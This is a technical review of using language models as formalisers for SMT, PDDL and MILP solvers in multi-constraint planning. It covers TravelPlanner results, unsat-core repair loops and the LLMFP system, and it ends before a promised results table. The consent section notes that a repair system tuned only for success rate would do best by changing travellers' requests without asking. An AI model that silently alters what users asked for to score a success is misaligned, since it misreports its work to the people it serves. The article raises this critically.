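# Coupling language models to formal solvers for multi-constraint planning

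## Planning under several constraints at once, and what a solver does

Many everyday plans must satisfy several requirements at once. A holiday must fit both a budget and an airline's timetable, and a factory schedule must respect machine capacity as well as delivery dates. Computer scientists and operations researchers have written programs for such problems for decades, but those programs accept only formal input, such as variables, inequalities and logical formulas. Most people state what they want in ordinary prose. Large language models can generate text and code from prose, so researchers have begun using them to translate people's requests into formal input for the older programs.

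A language model that writes the plan itself, without using the older programs, is a *direct planner*. A *formaliser* is a language model that writes only the formal problem and leaves the search for a plan to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formal constraints, or for the best such values. The *encoding* is the formal problem that the formaliser passes to the solver, including its variables, constraints and any objective.

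### A trip with two constraints

A traveller wants to spend two nights in another city for at most $600. A morning flight costs $300 and an evening flight $180. A central hotel costs $160 a night and an outer one $110. The traveller also wants to visit a museum, and only the morning flight arrives in time.

| Flight | Hotel | Cost | Within $600? | Museum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| morning | central | 300 + 2 × 160 = $620 | no | yes |
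| morning | outer | 300 + 2 × 110 = $520 | yes | yes |
| evening | central | 180 + 2 × 160 = $500 | yes | no |
| evening | outer | 180 + 2 × 110 = $400 | yes | no |

The traveller would rather have the morning flight and the central hotel. Each is affordable on its own, but together they cost $620, which is over budget. Switching to the evening flight saves the most ($120, against $100 for the outer hotel), but the traveller would then miss the museum. Only the morning flight with the outer hotel stays within budget and keeps the museum visit. The choice of flight affects both how much is left for the hotel and whether the museum fits into the programme, so the traveller can't finalise one choice without checking the others.

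Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, describe problems of this kind by their variables, by the domain of values open to each variable, and by constraints, which are true-or-false rules about one or more variables. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and breaks no constraint. For the trip:

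- Variables: flight *F*, hotel *H*, museum visit *V*.
- Domains: *F* is morning or evening, *H* is central or outer, *V* is yes or no.
- Constraints: *V* = yes; if *V* = yes, then *F* = morning; price(*F*) + 2 × rate(*H*) ≤ 600.

That makes eight possible assignments, few enough to check by hand. But *n* variables with *d* values each have *dⁿ* possible assignments, while the description of the problem grows only about as fast as the list of variables and values. This difference is the main theoretical reason to have a language model write the description and a solver do the search.

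### How an SMT solver finds the plan

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of determining whether a logical formula is satisfiable with respect to some logical theory, such as arithmetic (Barrett and Tinelli, 2018, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*). SAT, the simpler problem without a theory, has only variables that are true or false. "Takes the morning flight" fits into SAT directly, but a budget is awkward to express because the addition must also be encoded in true-or-false variables.

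Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research, accepts input from the programming language Python. The whole trip takes a few lines:

```
from z3 import *
morning, central, museum = Bools('morning central museum')
flight = If(morning, 300, 180)
hotel  = 2 * If(central, 160, 110)

s = Solver()
s.add(museum)                     # the traveller wants the visit
s.add(Implies(museum, morning))   # the visit needs the morning flight
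s.add(flight + hotel <= 600)      # the budget
print(s.check())
print(s.model())
```

The search for a plan happens inside `check()`; the code itself doesn't describe how to do it. De Moura and Bjørner (2011) explain the standard way to organise this search in an article also titled *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*. A SAT solver handles the logic and treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable. A separate theory solver checks whether the inequalities set to true can all hold together as arithmetic. The SAT solver has three operations: it *propagates* what follows from the choices so far, *decides* the value of another variable when nothing more follows, and *backtracks* when it reaches a contradiction.

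On the trip, a run could go like this. The first constraint makes `museum` true, and propagation through the second makes `morning` true. Nothing yet forces the hotel, so the solver decides, say, that `central` is true. As pure logic this is consistent. The theory solver then computes 300 + 320 = 620, which contradicts the budget inequality, and the conflict goes back to the SAT solver as a new clause, a *theory lemma*: not the morning flight, or not the central hotel, or not within budget. Since the flight and the budget are already fixed, propagation makes `central` false. The theory solver checks 300 + 220 = 520 and finds no conflict. Z3 prints "sat", for satisfiable, and the values: morning flight, outer hotel, museum. (Logicians call such a set of values a model, hence `s.model()`. It has nothing to do with language models.)

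If the trip also had restaurants and attractions to choose, the lemma would rule out every plan containing that flight and that hotel. De Moura and Bjørner point out that the process always ends, because a formula has finitely many inequalities and so allows finitely many lemmas. According to *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, Z3's default engine uses a refinement of this scheme called CDCL(T), short for conflict-driven clause learning with theories.

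In the job-shop scheduling problem that de Moura and Bjørner use as their running example, each task's start time is a variable. An inequality keeps the tasks in a job in order by requiring each task to start no earlier than the previous task's start time plus its duration. If two tasks need the same machine, an either-or constraint requires one to finish before the other begins. In principle, each either-or constraint doubles the number of cases, which is where the SAT part of the solver is useful.

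Suppose now that the traveller has only $500, but the cheapest trip with a morning flight costs $520. Z3 returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) because no assignment meets every constraint. It can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold together. As *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025) shows, the programmer attaches a label to a constraint when adding it, and the core consists of such labels. Here the core is the wish for the museum, the rule about the morning flight, and the budget. Dropping any one of the three makes a trip possible again.

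### PDDL planners and MILP solvers

SMT solvers take in formulas and return values. Two other kinds of solver take in differently shaped problems.

A planner for PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, takes a set of actions, a starting state and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. For the trip, "take the morning flight" would have the effect of arriving before noon, and "visit the museum" would have arrival before noon as a precondition. The budget would need the numeric extension of the language, with each purchase lowering the money left. PDDL suits problems where the difficulty is the order of steps, which warehouse robots face all the time but which hardly arises in planning the trip.

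A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver takes a linear objective and linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, and returns the best assignment or reports that none exists. Let *x* be 1 for the morning flight and 0 for the evening one, and *y* be 1 for the central hotel and 0 for the outer one. The cost is 400 + 120*x* + 100*y*, the museum requires *x* = 1, and the budget requires 120*x* + 100*y* ≤ 200. The traveller prefers the central hotel, so the objective is to maximise *y*. A typical MILP solver first ignores the whole-number restriction and gets *y* = 0.8. It then splits the problem into a branch with *y* = 1, which breaks the budget, and a branch with *y* = 0, which is feasible and therefore the best available. Solutions found without the whole-number restriction also give the solver a bound on how good any remaining plan could be, so it can prove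 that a plan is the best one. The solver families overlap, and Z3, for example, also accepts an objective to maximise or minimise.

### Who does what, and what the guarantee covers

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, split the work of answering a reasoning problem into three steps: parsing the text into a formal description, planning the chain of reasoning, and executing it. A language model that reasons step by step in prose does all three. In earlier systems that had the model write an ordinary program, the model still did the parsing and planning, and the computer only executed the program. SatLM has the model parse the text and leaves the other two steps to the solver. The two kinds of code in Amonkar and colleagues' experiments divide the work in a similar way. When a model writes free-form Python, it has to supply both the constraints and a search algorithm, but when it writes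 for Z3, it can call an existing function to do the search. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, argue for combining the two because language models can handle loosely worded requests but are poor at rigorous combinatorial search, while solvers are good at that search but poor at handling such requests.

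People hope to get two guarantees from a solver that a direct planner doesn't offer. A solver is *sound* if every plan it returns satisfies all the constraints in the encoding and it reports "unsatisfiable" only when no plan can. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever the encoding allows one.

Both properties concern the encoding, not the traveller's wishes. Ye and colleagues therefore describe the answer as correct "with respect to the parsed specification". Suppose the formaliser forgets that the stay is two nights and adds the hotel rate only once. The morning flight and the central hotel then come to $460, and a sound solver may return them, though the traveller will pay $620, which is over the $600 budget. If the formaliser instead writes the budget as $500, a complete solver correctly reports that the encoding has no solution, even though a $520 trip exists. If the encoding omits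 the museum, the solver may choose the evening flight. Each of these mistakes is a *translation error*, a difference between the request and the encoding.

Time also limits completeness in practice. Hao and colleagues state that their method is guaranteed to generate a plan if one exists, but they stop the solver after 30 minutes per request, and a search that hits this limit does not show whether a plan exists. For some kinds of constraint, more time would not help. No procedure can decide every problem that multiplies whole-number unknowns together, and on such problems Z3 may answer "unknown" or never stop. This matters less here than the time limit, because budgets and timetables seldom need more than addition and comparison.

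### TravelPlanner

Much of the evidence on solver-backed planning comes from one benchmark, *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 1,225 travel requests in English, split into 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Each request specifies a departure city, a destination, dates, the number of people and a budget. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities.

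The plans draw on a closed set of databases with 3,827,361 flights, 17,603 distances between cities, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions, 5,064 places to stay and a list of 312 cities. The data is only partly real. The flights come from records for March 2022, but each fare is the distance multiplied by a random factor, and restaurants are assigned to cities at random. The search space is large even for a short trip. A city has about 30 restaurants on average, so for the meals alone there are more than five trillion ways to assign a different restaurant to each of the nine meals in a three-day trip.

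Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for every TravelPlanner request. TravelPlanner then reset each budget using the cost of that plan, in case the original budgets were too generous. Every request therefore has at least one solution, so if an encoding of a request is unsatisfiable, the encoding must contain a mistake.

A plan must satisfy up to 13 constraints. Five are *hard constraints*, which the traveller states in the request, and eight are *commonsense constraints*, which the evaluation checks even though the request does not mention them.

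| Constraint | What a valid plan must do |
|---|---|
| **Hard (in the request)** | |
| Budget | keep the total cost within the stated sum |
| Room rule | respect needs about parties, smoking, children under 10, pets or visitors |
| Room type | book an entire, private or shared room, or avoid a shared one |
| Cuisine | include the cuisines asked for |
| Transportation | avoid flights, or avoid self-driving |
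| **Commonsense (not in the request)** | |
| Within sandbox | use only entries from the databases |
| Complete information | leave out nothing essential, such as a night's lodging |
| Within current city | keep each day's activities in that day's city |
| Reasonable city route | change cities in a sensible order |
| Diverse restaurants | never repeat a restaurant |
| Diverse attractions | never repeat an attraction |
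| Non-conflicting transportation | not mix, for example, flights with self-driving |
| Minimum nights stay | stay as many nights as the lodging requires |

Easy requests have one traveller and a budget. Medium requests are for two to eight people and add one constraint on room rule, room type or cuisine. Hard requests have three constraints from a pool that also includes transportation. The eight commonsense constraints are more debatable than those stated in the requests. One rules out repeating a restaurant, for example, though many people would eat twice at a restaurant they liked. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects their own consensus. For a formaliser, these eight are *unstated constraints*, which have to enter the encoding from a source other than the request.

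A request can have more than one correct plan, so GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, converts each written plan into a structured table, and scripts test the table against each constraint. The benchmark reports the results at several levels of strictness. The *delivery rate* is the share of requests for which a plan is produced within 30 steps. The *micro pass rate* is the share of applicable constraints passed, pooled across all plans. The *macro pass rate* is the share of plans that pass every applicable constraint. The benchmark calculates both pass rates separately for hard and commonsense constraints. The *final pass rate* is the share of requests for which the delivered plan passes every applicable constraint in both groups.

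Taken as four plans under two constraints, the four versions of the small trip pass five of eight checks, a micro rate of 62.5%, but only one plan passes both of its checks, a macro rate of 25%. More constraints widen the gap. A planner that met each of 13 constraints 90% of the time, independently, would produce a fully valid plan about one time in four.

Xie and colleagues included a baseline that chooses items separately, like the traveller at the start. It takes the cheapest transport, lodging and restaurant, and picks attractions at random. On the test set it satisfied 52.4% of the hard constraints and had a final pass rate of zero. None of its plans met all eight commonsense constraints, probably in good part because always choosing the cheapest restaurant tends to repeat the same one.

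Scores on the benchmark depend on which of two settings is used. In the *two-stage* setting, the system must first find the flights and hotels itself with search tools. In the *sole-planning* setting, it receives the relevant data with the request and only has to plan. GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate on the test set was 0.6% in the two-stage setting and 4.4% in the sole-planning setting. Hard-constraint rates are even harder to compare because descriptions of how they are calculated differ. According to the benchmark's OSU NLP Group project page, the calculation excludes plans that fail the sandbox or completeness check, whereas *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes an evaluator that counts them as failures. This difference does not affect the final pass rate, because a plan that fails either check has already failed a commonsense constraint. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still reports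 the final pass rate under the original definition.

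## Translating travel requests into SMT constraints

*Large Language Models Can Plan Your Travels Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that translates TravelPlanner requests into input for the Z3 solver. The final version was published under a different title in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The language model writes instructions for encoding the request, then turns them into Python code that looks up the travel data and calls the solver. The model never picks a flight or a hotel itself.

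### One constraint from request to plan

One published request is for a five-day trip for three people from Atlanta to two cities in Minnesota, on a budget of $7,900. The trip has three legs, including the return home, and the encoding has to specify which days they can fall on.

The model first writes *steps*, which are short English instructions for the encoding. For the journey dates of a trip like this one, the steps are to create a date variable for each journey, to put the first journey on the first day and the last on the last day, and to let the second fall on any day in between. In simplified form, the code that the model then writes amounts to this:

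```
s.add(first == 0, last == 4)
s.add(first < second, second < last)
```

Day numbering starts at zero, so day 4 is the fifth day. The model's sample code for this kind of step came from a three-day trip with two journeys and had only two lines, one per journey. The model had to work out the two inequalities from the English instruction.

Z3 searches for the travel dates along with the rest of the plan. In the published plan for Minnesota, the travellers go by taxi on the first, second and fifth days, which gives them one night in Minneapolis and three in St. Cloud. The ride from Atlanta to Minneapolis takes 16 hours and 26 minutes and costs $1,821. Few people would choose it, but it meets the constraints because the travellers had only ruled out driving themselves, and the encoding has a budget but no limit on the length of a journey.

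The steps come in nine groups: destination cities, departure dates, transportation methods, flights, driving, restaurants, attractions, accommodation and budget. The model translates one group at a time into code, with sample code for that group in the prompt. The code can call functions that search the benchmark's databases for cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, and return details such as prices, arrival times and house rules.

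Some constraints change form in translation. The Minnesota travellers want accommodation that allows parties, but the database lists only what a place forbids, such as "No parties". The constraint must therefore require that "No parties" is absent from the rules of every place booked. A formaliser that searches for a place with the rule "parties" will find nothing.

### What the three worked examples supply

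Hao and colleagues wrote out the steps by hand for three requests from the benchmark's training set, and the prompt includes all three each time the model writes steps for a new request. The first is the Minnesota trip. The second is a seven-day trip through three cities in Colorado for five people, who bring pets and children, want four cuisines and would rather not share rooms. The third is a three-day trip to Milwaukee for two people, who want private rooms and no flights. Together, the examples cover every trip length and every number of cities in the benchmark.

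The examples supply most of the modelling. They contain the division into nine groups, the variables in each group, the search function to call and the arithmetic for adding up the costs, as well as constraints that no traveller mentions, such as never repeating a restaurant. The sample code is more detailed still. On a travel day, for instance, it puts breakfast in the new city if the travellers arrive before 5:00 and in the old city if they arrive after 10:00, and leaves the choice to the solver in between. With all this in the prompt, the model mostly adapts a template to a new number of days, cities and wishes. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that writing such steps and code for a new kind of problem takes a lot of time.

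The template also leaves part of the search outside Z3. If the travellers name a state instead of a city, a Python loop goes through the possible city combinations and creates a new solver for each. In a state with 20 cities, a two-city trip has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and a three-city trip has 6,840 ordered triples. If only a few combinations allow a valid plan, the program may have to call the solver many times before it finds one. Hao and colleagues shorten the loop by first trying cities that have transport from the departure city.

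### Final pass rates with the models of 2024

All the language models in the main comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now dated. The direct planners received all the necessary data along with the request (the sole-planning setting). One of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, was an early *reasoning model*, trained to generate long intermediate reasoning before it answers.

| System | Language model | Validation set (180 requests) | Test set (1,000 requests) |
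|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planner | GPT-4 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Direct planner | o1-preview | 10.0% | – |
| Formaliser with Z3 | Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| Formaliser with Z3 | GPT-4 | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Formaliser with Z3 | Mistral-Large | 66.7% | 67.8% |

The two approaches also failed differently. As a direct planner, GPT-4 returned a plan for all 1,000 test requests, but only 44 of the plans were valid. As a formaliser, it returned 915 plans, of which 902 were valid. Of the formaliser's 98 failures, 85 were requests without a plan and 13 were plans that broke a constraint. Mistral-Large was much weaker overall, but 97% of the plans it returned on the test set were valid.

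Hao and colleagues also tested a version in which the model first copies the details of the request into a JSON form with fixed fields, then writes the steps. This raised the final pass rate on the validation set to 98.9% with GPT-4, 98.3% with Claude 3 Opus and 84.4% with Mistral-Large. On the test set, the rate with GPT-4 was 97.0%. They left this version out of the main comparison because the direct planners had received the requests only as prose.

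It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the solver, because the formaliser's prompts were made for this benchmark. Hao and colleagues took the prompts' three examples from its 45 training requests and tuned the wording on the rest, with some adjustments for each model. For Claude 3 Opus one extra sentence was enough, while Mistral-Large needed additional sample code and an instruction to avoid loops. The test requests asked for the same kinds of things as the training requests. I expect a lower rate on requests that fit the template less well, and *ChinaTravel*, a benchmark with more open-ended requests, gives some support for this.

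In *ChinaTravel* (2024), systems that combined a language model with symbolic methods succeeded on 37.0% of requests, compared with 2.60% for language models alone. The combined systems' success rate was still far below 93.9%.

### Why solvable requests went without a plan

Every TravelPlanner request has a solution, so a missing plan indicates a faulty encoding, a crashed program or a search that ran out of time.

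Mistral-Large failed most often by wrongly encoding requests for no shared rooms. It should have required that "Shared room" be absent from the type of each place booked. Instead, it required the type "not shared room", which no place in the database has, so Z3 correctly found the encoding unsatisfiable. Hao and colleagues report that 15.0% of requests got no plan, and that this mistake accounted for 7.8 of those percentage points. They attribute it to the absence of this room type from the examples. However, the Colorado request in the published prompt does ask for no shared rooms, so they may be referring to an earlier version of the prompt.

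Claude 3 Opus made a similar mistake on the training requests. For families with young children, it sometimes wrote a step about places where children under 10 are not allowed, when it should have excluded places with the rule "No children under 10". Hao and colleagues added one sentence to its prompt explaining how to translate such requests into rules to exclude.

The time limit matters less, since the solver exceeded 30 minutes on only 1.3% of the 1,180 requests, or about 15 of them. Only one of these was in the validation set, and the solver averaged 38.39 seconds on the other 179 validation requests. The language model was slower, taking about 207 of the total 246 seconds per request for the form, the steps and the code. The average cost with GPT-4 was $0.74 per request. These timings come from the version with the JSON form, which failed on 30 test requests. If the 1.3% refers to the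 same runs, the solver ran out of time on nearly half of those 30.

More time or a faster solver would help with these cases. Hao and colleagues suggest trying cheaper options first, or switching to a MILP solver when the constraints and objective are all linear. Neither would help with the room types, because the solver had correctly solved a set of constraints that didn't match the request.

Some later systems avoid generated solver code. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modeled a planner on Hao and colleagues' system but used a fixed Z3 program. The planner calls the language model once per request to extract the requirements, and the program does the rest. They tested it on 500 trips disrupted by the loss of a flight, a hotel or an attraction. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a case took 5.1 seconds on average, and the planner found a valid new trip in 96.0% of the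 375 cases that had one. The task differs from TravelPlanner's, so the rates aren't comparable, but this planner clearly makes fewer model calls.

*CRAFT* (2026), a paper on route planning, points out that a fixed program supports only a fixed set of constraints, however freely people can phrase their requests. If a traveller wants something the programmer didn't foresee, the program needs new code, which a formaliser that writes code can at least attempt to produce.

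### Reworded prompts and new domains

Because the prompts contain so much of the modelling, Hao and colleagues tested whether the system depended on the prompts' exact wording. For each of the 180 validation requests, GPT-4o reworded the entire prompts for writing steps and code, including the examples. GPT-4's final pass rate was 93.3% with the original prompts and 86.7% with the reworded ones, a loss of about 12 requests, which Hao and colleagues regard as small. They didn't reword the travellers' requests, so the test doesn't show how well the system handles unusually worded ones.

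They then tried the system on four problems unrelated to travel, with 25 random scenarios for each. GPT-4o received one travel example and a few lines about the new problem. The goal is to find the best possible plan, so the main measure is the *optimal rate*, the share of scenarios in which the returned plan is optimal. The baseline was GPT-4o with search tools but no solver.

| Problem | Goal | Plan returned | Optimal | Optimal without solver |
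|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block picking | pick ten different blocks of the permitted colours with the highest total score | 100% | 92% | 4% |
| Task allocation | divide tasks among three robots so that the last one finishes as early as possible | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Travelling salesman | visit ten cities by the shortest route | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Warehouse | do 3 to 10 tasks at suitable stations and return by the shortest route | 84% | 72% | 0% |

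The few lines about each problem included hints as well as the goal. For task allocation, they specified that the number of tasks given to a robot can't be negative. For the travelling salesman, they specified that city numbers must stay within range and that the route has nine distances, because it doesn't return to the start. The model had no worked example from the new domain, but people had already anticipated some of the mistakes it might make.

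Hao and colleagues traced each failure to its cause. In two block-picking scenarios, the model left out the constraint that the blocks must be different, although the description mentioned it, so Z3 picked the same high-scoring blocks several times. In two task-allocation scenarios, the code passed values to a function in the wrong form and crashed.

In four warehouse scenarios, the model created one variable for each station to be visited, then set the first and last variables to the starting point. This made the encoding contradictory, since the same variable had to equal both a real station and the start. In three others, it confused a station's position in a list with the station's number, so Z3 minimised the wrong distances and returned a plan that looked normal but wasn't the best. With 25 scenarios per problem, each failure lowers the success rate by four percentage points, so the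 differences between the first three problems mean little.

### Unsatisfiable cores as a starting point for repair

People sometimes ask for trips that really are impossible, such as the small museum trip on a budget of $500. Its unsatisfiable core had three members: the museum, the timetable rule and the budget. But the traveller can't change the timetable, and a programmer can keep it out of the core by adding that rule without a label:

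```
s = Solver()
s.add(Implies(museum, morning))            # timetable, no label
s.assert_and_track(museum, 'wants museum')
s.assert_and_track(flight + hotel <= 500, 'budget')
print(s.check())
print(s.unsat_core())
```

Z3 prints "unsat" and a core with two members, the museum and the budget. The timetable rule still applies, but the core now lists only constraints the traveller could give up.

A core identifies a conflict but not a way to resolve it. For that, Bjørner uses a *correction set*, a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. This example has two minimal correction sets, the museum alone and the budget alone. Without the museum, the evening flight and the central hotel cost exactly $500. If the traveller would rather keep the museum, the program can use Z3 to find the cheapest trip that includes it, which costs $520.

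Cores can also be larger than necessary. If the traveller had a labelled wish for a window seat, an unminimised core might include it even though it plays no part in the conflict. Z3 has a setting that minimises cores, so that removing any one member resolves that conflict, though others may remain. If the traveller also wanted a hotel with a pool and neither hotel had one, the first core might contain only the pool, and the clash between museum and budget would appear only after the traveller gave up the pool.

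*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a factory-planning system. In a test case with two conflicts, the second unsatisfiable core appeared only after the first repair. In one conflict, the user wanted a product depth of 2 mm, but the drilling module could only handle 5 to 10 mm, so the system proposed changing the depth to 5 mm.

### The repair loop and its tests

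When an encoding is unsatisfiable in Hao and colleagues' system, the language model receives the unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all be met together, and can look up more information before suggesting a change. In their example, a traveller wants to go from St. Petersburg to Rockford, and the core shows that the first flight is invalid. The model checks the flights, finds none on that route, looks up where the traveller could fly instead and suggests one of those cities. The traveller can accept, refuse, explain a preference or propose something else. Once they agree on a change, the model edits the code and Z3 runs again. If the new encoding is still unsatisfiable, the process repeats with a new core.

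For TravelPlanner requests, the model may suggest raising the budget, changing destinations, or dropping a preference for a type of room or transport. It is prompted to change as little as possible.

TravelPlanner has no impossible requests, so Hao and colleagues created some. They altered 12 training requests so that no plan could satisfy them, and they built a new dataset, *UnsatChristmas*, with 39 impossible requests for international trips in Christmas week 2023. These requests can require non-stop flights, particular airlines or certain kinds of attraction, and 27 of them are impossible for more than one reason.

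Simulated users took the place of travellers. One agreed to every suggestion, while each of the others refused to give up one particular thing, such as the budget or the destination, and said so when a suggestion affected it. A repair counted as successful if the system reached a feasible plan within 10 rounds. The table gives averages over all the simulated users.

| Version of the system | UnsatChristmas | Altered TravelPlanner requests |
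|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Full system, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Users answer only yes or no | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Model doesn't see the core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| No solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The drop without the solver is large, but the comparison isn't quite even, because without Z3 to check a changed request, the model had to make all its suggestions in a single round. Still, the full system had already repaired 63.7% and 65.0% of the cases within three rounds, so extra attempts probably don't explain the whole difference.

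The evidence for showing the core to the model is more mixed. It clearly helped on UnsatChristmas, but on the altered TravelPlanner requests the five-point gain amounts to only 3 of 60 runs. For users who refused to raise their budget, the version without the core did slightly better on both datasets. These users were also the hardest to satisfy on UnsatChristmas, where the full system found a plan for 59.0% of them within 10 rounds. Some of their requests may have been impossible to repair without raising the budget.

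### Consent to the changes

Each of these repairs changes what someone asked for. A traveller who wanted Rockford gets a plan for another city, and a factory customer who wanted 2 mm gets 5 mm. The success rate counts both as solved because it measures only whether there is a feasible plan at the end. On UnsatChristmas, the user who agreed to everything had a success rate of 89.7%, well above the average. A system tuned only for this measure would do best by changing requests without asking the user.

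Consent matters even more when the request was possible all along. If Mistral-Large's mistake about shared rooms had led into the repair loop, the system might have asked travellers to drop a wish that many places in the database could meet. The core would have contained the faulty constraint, but a traveller could have spotted the mistake only if the suggestion showed what the encoding required. In the small example, "raise your budget from $500 to $520" would alert a traveller who had said $600, while "raise your budget to $520" might confuse them.

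Yuan and colleagues apply a stricter rule in their study of disrupted trips. The planner may not silently relax the traveller's requirements, and it must refuse when no valid trip remains. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, their Z3 planner refused all 125 impossible cases, but with DeepSeek V4 Flash and the same solver code, it refused only 68.0% of them.

Even a planner that meets every stated requirement can change more of a trip than the traveller would like. After a single disruption, Yuan and colleagues' Z3 planner changed 6.6 parts of the trip on average and kept about 65% of the original arrangements. IPyHOPPER, a plan-repair program that uses no language model, changed one part and kept about 93%. The Z3 planner had no objective for staying close to the accepted trip, so it could replace hotels and attractions that were still available.

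## Building an optimisation problem without task-specific examples

The travel system gets much of its modelling from three worked examples, so a supply chain or a staff rota would need new ones. *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2025) describes a more general system, LLMFP (LLM-based formalized programming), whose prompts contain no task-specific examples. LLMFP treats planning as an optimisation problem of finding the values *x* that minimise *f*(*x*), subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ 0 and *h*(*x*) = 0. The objective *f* is a quantity such as total cost, while *g* expresses limits and *h* expresses requirements that two amounts be equal.

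### The coffee supply chain

In the paper's main example, a company buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two roasteries into light or dark coffee, and delivers the coffee to three cafés. The suppliers can provide 150, 50 and 100 units of beans. The cafés need 20, 30 and 40 units of light coffee and 20, 20 and 100 units of dark. The company wants to minimise the total cost of shipping the beans, roasting them and delivering the coffee.

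In one test question, demand at café 2 rises by 29%. The café then needs 38.7 units of light coffee and 25.8 of dark, which LLMFP rounds up to 39 and 26. The encoding has 22 whole-number variables: six for beans sent from suppliers to roasteries, four for light and dark coffee roasted, and twelve for deliveries. The objective is the sum of each amount times its unit cost.

| Constraint | Formal version | Kind |
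|---|---|---|
| Capacity | beans a supplier sends − its capacity ≤ 0 | *g* |
| Demand | coffee a café needs − coffee it receives ≤ 0 | *g* |
| No negative amounts | −(each amount) ≤ 0 | *g* |
| Roasting | beans a roastery receives − coffee it roasts = 0 | *h* |
| Delivery | coffee a roastery roasts − coffee it delivers = 0 | *h* |

The demand and delivery constraints apply to light and dark coffee separately. Z3 finds a plan that costs 2,612, of which 730 is for beans, 1,212 for roasting and 670 for deliveries. One direct planner produces a valid plan for the same question, but it costs 2,767. Another reports a cost of 2,150, below the true minimum, and delivers only 80 of the 100 units of dark coffee that café 3 needs.

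The roasting constraint is easy to forget because it is obvious that coffee requires beans. Without this constraint, Z3 would return a plan that includes no bean purchases and costs 1,882.

### Five stages from description to plan

LLMFP divides the work into five stages, each with its own prompt. In the first, the *definer*, the language model reads the general description of the task and lists the goal, decision variables and constraints in plain English. The prompt instructs the model to check every pair of decision variables for relations, including "unmentioned commonsense" ones. The coffee problem has five kinds of variable, which make ten pairs. Considering one of these pairs, beans shipped and coffee roasted, should lead the model to the roasting constraint.

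In the *formulator* stage, the model considers the specific question and describes the variables in JSON. Each entry has six fields, including the number of variables, the source of their data and any requirements they must meet. The 29% increase first appears in the encoding at this stage. The prompt includes two examples, one about choosing coloured blocks and one about the travelling salesman, which are the same for all tasks of this type.

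The *code generator* stage turns the JSON into Python code for Z3. If the code crashes, the model can rewrite it up to five times.

In the *result formatter* stage, the model puts the solver's values into a fixed format, then comments on whether the plan meets each constraint and makes sense in reality. This can reveal a missing constraint. Suppose the model had left out the rule against negative amounts. Shipping a unit from supplier 3 to roastery 2 costs 7, so a shipment of minus one unit would save 7, and Z3 could lower the total without limit by combining such shipments. The model may still identify the error at this stage, because a shipment of minus 50 units is impossible.

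The last stage is *self-assessment*. The model rates the outputs of the first three stages as correct or incorrect. If an output is faulty, the model rewrites it and continues from there, for at most five rounds.

The checks can be wrong. In the published coffee run, the model wrongly flagged café 2 for receiving 39 units of light coffee instead of 30. The 30 was the old demand, and 39 would meet a requirement of at least 30 anyway. The self-assessment still rated all three stages as correct, which they were.

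### Adding time to the variables

Some tasks need a sequence of actions. For these, Hao and colleagues skip the definer, because the task description already lists each action's preconditions and effects. The encoding gives every fact and every action a time step. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a robot arm restacks blocks, `on[b, c, t]` is true if block *b* is on block *c* at step *t*. In simplified form, the rule for picking up a block looks like this:

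```
for t in range(T):
    for b in blocks:
        s.add(Implies(pickup[b, t],
                      And(clear[b, t], on_table[b, t], arm_empty[t],
                          holding[b, t+1], Not(on_table[b, t+1]))))
```

If the arm picks up a block at step *t*, the block must be clear and on the table at that step, and the arm must be empty. At the next step the arm holds the block. Other constraints allow only one action per step and require the goal to hold at the final step *T*.

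Facts that an action doesn't affect must carry over to the next step, or Z3 could move the other blocks without using the arm. Hao and colleagues supplied the function that does this, so people still wrote one of the trickier parts of the encoding.

To find the shortest plan, a program can start with a small length *T* and raise it until the encoding becomes satisfiable. Each unsatisfiable result proves that no plan of that length exists, provided the encoding is correct.

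The starting state is a common source of error. A Blocksworld question usually lists only the true facts, so the code must set all the others to false. GPT-4o sometimes left some of them unset, and Z3 could then assign them whatever values made a plan work. A similar error occurred in Sokoban, a box-pushing game that Hao and colleagues tested separately. The code declared which squares were adjacent but not which weren't, so Z3 treated distant squares as neighbours to shorten the route. LLMFP still solved 12 of the 15 Sokoban puzzles, compared with 4 for o1-preview.

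### Results on nine tasks

The main experiment has nine tasks. Besides Coffee, the multi-constraint tasks are Workforce (staffing two weeks of shifts at the lowest pay), Facility (deciding which of five plants to close), Task allocation and Warehouse. The last two resemble the problems of the same names used to test the travel system. The other four tasks, which involve sequences of actions, are Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld (the same puzzle with meaningless names), Movie (collecting snacks and rewinding a film) and Gripper (robots carrying balls between rooms).

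In the "code" baseline, the model is asked to write a Python program, which may use any package or solver. The table shows optimal rates in per cent, and its last row is the plain average of the nine rows above.

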